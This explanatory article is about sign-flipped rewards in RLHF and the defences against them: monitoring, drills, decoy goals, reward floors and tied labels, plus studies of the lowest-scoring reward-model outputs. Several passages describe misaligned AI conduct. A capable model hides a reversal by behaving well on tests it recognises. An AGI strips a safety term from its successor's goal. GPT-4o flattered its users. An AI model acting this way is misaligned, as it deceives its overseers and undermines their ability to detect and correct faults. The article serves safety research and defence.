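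A late reversal in RLHF can change a model's behavior quickly. In the simplified model used earlier for trial runs, each update multiplies the odds of the pleasant answer over the vile one by about 1.65, or divides them by 1.65 if training is reversed. The reference model gives the pleasant answer 50 times as often as the vile one. A reversal makes the two equally likely after about 8 updates, and after about 16 the vile answer is 50 times as likely. Real updates are noisier and often smaller, but a developer who looks at samples only every few hundred batches should expect to find the damage already done. Checking that often would still have been soon enough in 2019, when a style run had nearly 2,000 batches and looking at samples once, at almost any point, would have revealed the fault.

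The premise that a reversed system can't hide might not hold for a capable model. One participant in 2020 worried that such a model might recognise a test environment and behave well there because it could tell how its judges would react. Anirandis reports asking Shah a similar question, and came to agree with him that a reversal would plausibly survive training only if the system was already clever enough to think about concealment. That condition was reassuring in 2020, but it no longer rules out many systems, because developers now start reinforcement learning with models that can write long, competent programs.

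Training discourages a policy from hiding a reversal only if human monitors read the same outputs that the reward model scores. During a reversed run, bad outputs earn the highest reward, so a policy that writes good answers to deceive the monitors loses reward, and training makes such answers rarer. If the monitors use separate test prompts that the policy can recognise, it can behave well on those without losing reward. Monitors should therefore take most of their samples from the training batches.

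### Reversals after release

Anirandis came to worry mainly about errors in systems that keep learning after release, such as the misread flag in Branwen's example. There is less reason to expect someone to catch a reversal in time in these systems, because they have already passed their tests and reached their launch capability. Thousands of users may see the symptoms, but they can't stop the training.

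The developer can release each update to 1% of users first and compare it with the previous version. If the update raises the share of conversations that lead to a complaint from 2% to 4%, 10,000 conversations are more than enough to detect the change, since the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. But if the flag that records thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks is reversed, the program will count the extra complaints as praise. The comparison therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't use the flag, such as written complaints or a sample of conversations read by people.

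A faulty reward change can pass such tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The following month, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

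The automatic evaluations and a small user trial looked good before release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. Two days later, it changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The model learned to flatter because many users rated flattering answers highly, so this was not a reversal. Testers noticed a symptom before the launch, but they didn't have the authority to stop it on their impressions alone when the measurements were favourable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the measurements look good. Returning to a saved earlier version limited the episode to a few days.

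### Requiring evidence before a run continues

With a stop cord, training continues until somebody objects. A stricter rule would let it continue past fixed points only if the developer can show that doing so is safe. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The safety case for reversals at each fixed point could be short. It would need to show that the current policy has moved towards the better anchor outputs, that people have read samples from the training batches in every major subject, and that the saved earlier version loads and passes its own tests. If the signals conflict, for instance if the reward has risen but an outside judge prefers the older outputs, the run would stay paused until someone had explained why.

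A developer would also need evidence that the monitoring works, and can get it from drills. Now and then, someone starts a short training run of a small model with the reward negated, without telling the people on duty, and measures how long they take to stop it. A drill tests the whole response, including whether the alarm reaches someone who is awake and whether that person feels entitled to stop the run.

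Drills can't show that staff have a very small chance of missing a reversed run, because that would take too many drills. If staff catch all 10 reversed runs in a set of drills, the developer can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 26% of such runs. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure, and showing that they miss fewer than one in a million would take about three million.

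## Making a reversed reward less harmful

Design separation limits the damage from a reversal that gets past every test and monitor. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article for the website Arbital, that developers should keep an AI system's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death.

He began with a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a human mind, that contains an exact description, V, of what people value. V assigns a number to every possible outcome, so it specifies the worst outcome as precisely as the best. A program that maximises V differs by one sign from a program that maximises −V. A blackmailer could also use V to find the threat that would work best against the system.

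Yudkowsky accepted that developers can't stay far from every disaster. In his view, a system powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it, and the best anyone can do is prevent that change, just as a calculator's designers prevent 17 + 17 from giving −34. But he thought AI developers could try to stay well away from outcomes worse than extinction, because so few goals lead to them. Most simple goals would lead a powerful system to kill everyone, and only a goal that singled out the very worst outcomes would make it pursue them.

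Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, calls the reversed case SignFlip. In his example, people tell an AGI with a perfect copy of V to maximise V, but a cosmic ray flips the sign and the AGI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. He thinks error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried about human sign errors, which sanity checks and independent development teams could reduce.

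His real-life comparison is an email from 2016. An aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning from Google was real. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. He later said that he had meant to write "illegitimate". A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

In the 2020 online discussions, Dach argued that most sign errors would not lead to the worst outcome, and compared them to errors in ranking forum comments. Reversing the sort order puts the worst-rated comments at the top, but making each upvote lower a comment's score fills the top places with comments that nobody has voted on. Another participant doubted that anyone would train a single network by reinforcement learning and put it in control of the economy. Both points are reasons to think SignFlip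 is less likely, but neither helps once the system's main goal has reversed.

### A harmless event rated worst of all

One way to protect a system is to give it a decoy. Its goal becomes

U = V + W,

where W assigns an extremely low value to something harmless that nobody would otherwise make. Yudkowsky's example was a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If a fault negates U, the system covers the universe in such sheets. People would still die, but the outcome would be no worse than other kinds of extinction.

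Suppose one unit of resources lowers V by 1 if spent on tormenting people, and lowers W by 10 if spent on printing sheets.

| Goal | Value of a unit spent on torment | Value of a unit spent on sheets | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | −1 | −10 | Neither |
| −(V + W) | +1 | +10 | Prints sheets |
| −V + W | +1 | −10 | Torments people |

W has to count every sheet, because if it counted only the first, a reversed system would print one sheet and use all its remaining resources to cause torment.

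The last row of the table shows Anirandis's objection that a fault might negate V before the program adds W, which would make the decoy useless. In RLHF, V would be the reward model's score and W would be a term in the program that trains the policy. Swapped labels or a reversed optimiser would negate V but leave W unchanged.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which applies to systems that can redesign themselves. An AGI that maximises U would try to prevent the sheets from being printed. It might realise that anyone would print them only because U rates them as terrible, since a sign flip would make the AGI print them and a blackmailer could threaten to. Its best way to prevent the printing would then be to leave W out of its successor's goal, which would remove the protection against a sign flip.

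To fix this, he suggested that W describe a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the system would have a reason to keep W. The weight of W would have to be low enough that the system spent only a little effort preventing the event. Dach considered it dangerous to put anything irrelevant to human values into a powerful system's goal unless there was no alternative. Anirandis replied that limiting the effort spent on W didn't seem too hard.

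Anirandis also suggested training the reward model itself to rate an arbitrary decoy below torture. This partly answers the objection about V, because the labels would then cover the decoy along with everything else, and swapping them would make the decoy the highest-scoring output.

In the earlier example with three answers, the pleasant, dull and vile answers score +1, 0 and −4, and the reference model gives the vile one 1% of the time. Suppose the developer adds a row of asterisks as a fourth answer, trains the reference model to write it once in 1,000 answers, and has labelers rank it so far below the others that it scores −7. A policy trained on the reversed reward would then write asterisks about 97.5% of the time and the vile answer 2.4% of the time, down from 98% without the fourth answer. A correctly trained policy would almost never write asterisks.

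The reference model has to produce the decoy occasionally, or training could never reinforce it. The decoy must also be the whole answer, or a reversed policy could write the decoy and then add harmful text. Refusals and blank answers would make bad decoys, since a correctly trained policy should sometimes give them. If a contractor swaps the preferred and rejected columns in a file of medical comparisons, the decoy helps with medical questions only if that file also contains decoy pairs.

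### A goal that works in both directions

Stuart Armstrong proposed a goal that leads to a good outcome whether a system maximises or minimises it. In his simplest version, one excellent outcome is worth 1, another excellent outcome is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. Under certain assumptions about which gambles between outcomes are possible, a maximiser aims for the first and a minimiser for the second.

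His more practical version makes the goal the product XU, where U measures how good the outcome is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and X is some trivial feature of the world that the system can set to +1 or −1. To maximise XU, the system sets X to +1 and makes U as large as possible, which gives 1. To minimise it, the system sets X to −1 and again makes U as large as possible, which gives −1, so the outcome is equally good in both cases.

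Armstrong later suggested making X a historical fact, settled ten seconds after someone switches the system on. This weakens the protection:

| | X free | X already +1 | X already −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System maximises XU | U = 1 | U = 1 | U = 0 |
| System minimises XU | U = 1 | U = 0 | U = 1 |

A system that is reversed from the start can set X to −1 in its first ten seconds and then behave well. But if the sign flips a year after a correct start, the system has already set X to +1 and will aim for U = 0.

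Anirandis took a value of 0 to mean that the reversed system would merely kill everyone, but that depends on how the designers build the scale. If they rescale all human values to run from 0 to 1 without changing the order, 0 is the worst outcome imaginable. The reversed system would stop short of that outcome only if extinction and everything worse scored 0.

In RLHF, X could be +1 for answers that start with A and −1 for those that start with B. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three scores are 1 for the pleasant answer, 0.8 for the dull one and 0 for the vile one. If β shrinks in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.1, and the reference model uses both letters equally often, a policy trained on −XU gives the pleasant answer 88% of the time, as in correct training. Its answers start with B, so the developer could also see that the sign is wrong.

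When X is free, this design still works if a program negates U after rescaling, because the policy can compensate by changing the letter. It fails if the reversal happens earlier. A reward model trained on swapped labels gives the vile answer the highest score, which rescaling turns into U = 1. The policy then gives the vile answer about 98% of the time, whether it maximises or minimises XU. In an ordinary system, a later minus sign would cancel the effect of the swapped labels, but the product XU prevents this.

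### Leaving out how bad outcomes differ

Yudkowsky's preferred solution was to leave the worst outcomes out of the system's goal. He thought an early AGI should carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it would not need a description of which side effects are worst. If a fault flipped the sign of its goal, or removed parts of the goal and then flipped the sign, no part of the resulting goal would direct the system toward an outcome worse than death.

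This is also a reason not to build an early system that learns all human values, since whatever identifies V also identifies its minimum. Yudkowsky thought systems that learn from human-labeled examples, as in RLHF, might be an exception. The labelers could give every outcome that is "dead or worse" the same bad label. He warned that some simple fault might still recover the true V, but he thought equal labels would be a substantial improvement.

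In the three-answer example, the equivalent is a floor under the scores. If no answer can score below −1, the vile answer gets −1 instead of −4. The formula for the best policy then gives:

| Lowest possible score | Vile answer, correct training | Vile answer, reversed training |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (no floor) | 0.00008%, or 1 in 1.2 million | 98% |
| −2 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000 | 49% |
| −1 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,100 | 12% |
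| 0 | 0.24%, or 1 in 420 | 1.8% |

With the floor at −1, the reversed policy gives the dull answer 78% of the time and the pleasant one 11% of the time. A developer would find this policy annoying but not horrifying.

A program can apply the floor by replacing every score below −1 with −1. But if the labels were swapped, or an earlier line of code negated the scores, the vile answer already has a score of +4 at this step and the floor doesn't change it. If the program instead limits scores to between −1 and +1, the vile answer gets +1 wherever the sign was reversed, and the reversed policy gives that answer 12% of the time. However, an excellent answer and a good one then get the same reward if both score above +1, so the policy can't learn to distinguish them. The developer also has to set the scale's zero point before limiting the scores.

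A limit in the code still leaves the full ranking in the reward model, where the next refactor could expose it again. Equal labels go further, because they try to keep the ranking out. When both outputs in a pair are unacceptable, the labeler marks a tie, and the loss becomes

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.55 when they are 3 points apart, so training pulls them together. Swapping the two outputs doesn't change the formula, which means that a swapped label file leaves ties intact. A reversed optimiser would push tied scores apart, but it would normally show up in the logged loss.

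Suppose the 1% of bad answers in the example consists of 0.9% rude ones and 0.1% vile ones. If rude answers score −1 and vile ones −4, a reversed policy writes vile answers about 45 times as often as rude ones. If both score the same, rude answers stay nine times as common as vile ones, as in the reference model. Equal scores might also have helped in 2019. If the instructions had told labelers to rate explicit text no lower than gloomy text, the reversed GPT-2 would probably have written gloomy prose, which is much more common on the web pages it learned from.

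### Whether a model can learn values without disvalues

A reader who commented on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* could not imagine a way to learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue. The reader argued that value is relative, so to find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, you have to compare eating it with not eating it.

The objection is correct that every comparison has a losing side, but design separation requires only that the reward model not learn which unacceptable outcomes are worse than others. The model can still learn that a cheeseburger is better than hunger, and that hunger is better than any unacceptable outcome.

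In practice, it is hard to keep a reward model from learning which of two bad outputs is worse, because it can infer this from comparisons with a third output. Suppose that labelers never compare a rude answer with a vile one, but 73% of them prefer a dull answer to the rude one and 98% prefer it to the vile one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the rude answer then scores about 1 point below the dull one and the vile answer about 4 points below it. Leaving out pairs of bad outputs is therefore not enough. The developer needs to label those pairs as ties and to make every unacceptable output lose to every acceptable one. Because bad outputs would then lose every comparison with acceptable ones, training would keep lowering their scores, so the scores still need limits.

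### What equal labels cost

A floor makes correct training worse at avoiding the vile answer. In the example, a floor of −1 makes that answer about 400 times as common in the correct run, raising its rate to one in 3,100. That would be far too high for a chatbot with millions of users. If every vile answer does the same harm and nobody stops a reversed run, the floor reduces the expected number of vile answers only when the chance of a reversal is higher than about 1 in 2,700. That threshold comes from three invented answers, and monitoring raises it because people usually stop a reversed run before it does its full damage.

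A separate filter can make up much of the difference. If it blocks 99% of vile answers before users see them, the rate falls from 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 310,000. The filter has to detect vile answers, but it doesn't train the policy, so flipping its sign could not make the policy write more of them. The flipped filter would block ordinary answers and let vile ones through, and users would complain within minutes.

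Equal labels also leave a system with no preference when all its options are bad. Another reader on Arbital pointed out that an AGI built this way wouldn't care whether it caused extinction or something worse, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The reader added that the problem with W might return, because people's reasons for deleting the worst outcomes from the system's goal could also lead the system to change that goal.

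A language model can have the same problem with a difficult prompt. Suppose it has only two likely answers, which would score −2 and −4 without a floor, and the reference model gives them equally often. Without the floor, correct training would make the answer scoring −2 about 55 times as likely as the other. With a floor at −1, both answers score −1 and stay at 50%.

Yudkowsky's article suggests a partial remedy for bad outcomes short of death, which is for the system to detect the consequences and describe them to its operators, who then make the choice. In RLHF, labelers could rank an answer that refers the matter to a person above every unacceptable one. The policy could then avoid most dilemmas without having to rank the bad options. This works for a chatbot that can wait for a person but not for a system that has to act within a second.

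Tomasik discusses the same trade-off among ethical theories. Under "positive utilitarianism", only happiness counts. A reversed system with this goal would try to prevent happiness, and an empty universe would satisfy it. Classical utilitarianism counts both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering. Switching from the classical to the negative version wouldn't help, because both have the same worst outcome.

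But the safest theory depends on the error, and a design that makes a reversal less harmful can make other mistakes more harmful. In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, an AGI tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but slightly misunderstands happiness, and the minds it creates suffer from severe mental illness. Negative utilitarianism would be the safest goal in that case, since it gives a system no reason to create the creatures.

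### What real reward models rate lowest

Yudkowsky, Tomasik and Armstrong offered thought experiments, and the percentages above come from a formula for an ideal policy, not from training runs. But researchers have examined what real reward models rank lowest, which is what a reversed reward would push the policy to produce.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

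Two models from the same developer had very different lowest-scoring tokens. The one built on Gemma gave its lowest scores to words for violence, such as "murderers", along with "Hitler" and various slurs. For the one built on Llama, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code. The lowest was ".assertFalse", a programming command, followed by "homosexuals" and "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups score badly because they often appear in the rejected examples used in harmlessness training.

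Reversing the Gemma-based model would push the policy towards violence and abuse, much as the SignFlip example suggests, whereas reversing the Llama-based model would push it mainly towards broken code. The KL penalty would discourage most of these code fragments, since a reference model hardly ever answers a question about the greatest thing with ".assertFalse". The policy might then favour the offensive words further up the list. The study scored outputs without training any policy, so which would happen remains unknown.

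The reward models were also less reliable at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those of 12,515 visitors to a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. People put the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher. The website's visitors volunteered and don't represent the public, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between them.

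Christian and colleagues see reward models' lower sensitivity to differences between bad responses as a weakness, because a reward model should steer policies away from harm. They suggest it may arise because labelers are asked which response is better, and never which is worse. For design separation, this weakness is partly an advantage, since a reversed policy can't accurately target what people consider worst. But the Gemma-based model's list shows that this advantage is unreliable.

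Negating a score for "best" does not produce a score for "worst". Many tokens, including meaningless code, scored badly both when the researchers asked for the best thing ever and when they asked for the worst. A reversed reward therefore favours bad answers to the question, which may be cruel, irrelevant or unreadable. The researchers also searched for longer answers with extreme scores by repeatedly swapping tokens. For the Gemma-based model, they found three-token strings scoring below −12, while the lowest single token scored −9.6. A floor based on single-token scores could therefore fail to account for how low longer outputs can score.

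The difference between the two models comes partly from the language models they were built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The original language models had the same leanings before preference training.

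The 2026 study then trained new reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. On another dataset, most of the difference disappeared after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

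This matters for equal labels because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about which evils are worse than others before it becomes a reward model. Leaving those differences out of the preference data doesn't remove them from the reward model. Explicit ties push against them, but the 2026 study suggests that removing them this way may take a lot of data. Christian and colleagues looked mainly at mild differences between attractive values, so it is still unknown how strongly a reward model inherits a ranking of terrible outcomes.

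A developer can check a reward model before training a policy against it by having the reference model write, say, 100,000 answers to typical prompts, scoring them with the reward model, and reading the lowest-scoring hundred. A reversed run would reinforce these answers first. If they are dull, confused or rude, the labels and limits are working. If they are all of one horrifying kind, the developer knows which outputs still need ties. Reading the outputs of a short run with the reward deliberately negated would test the design more thoroughly, because the policy might find worse answers than any the reference model wrote.
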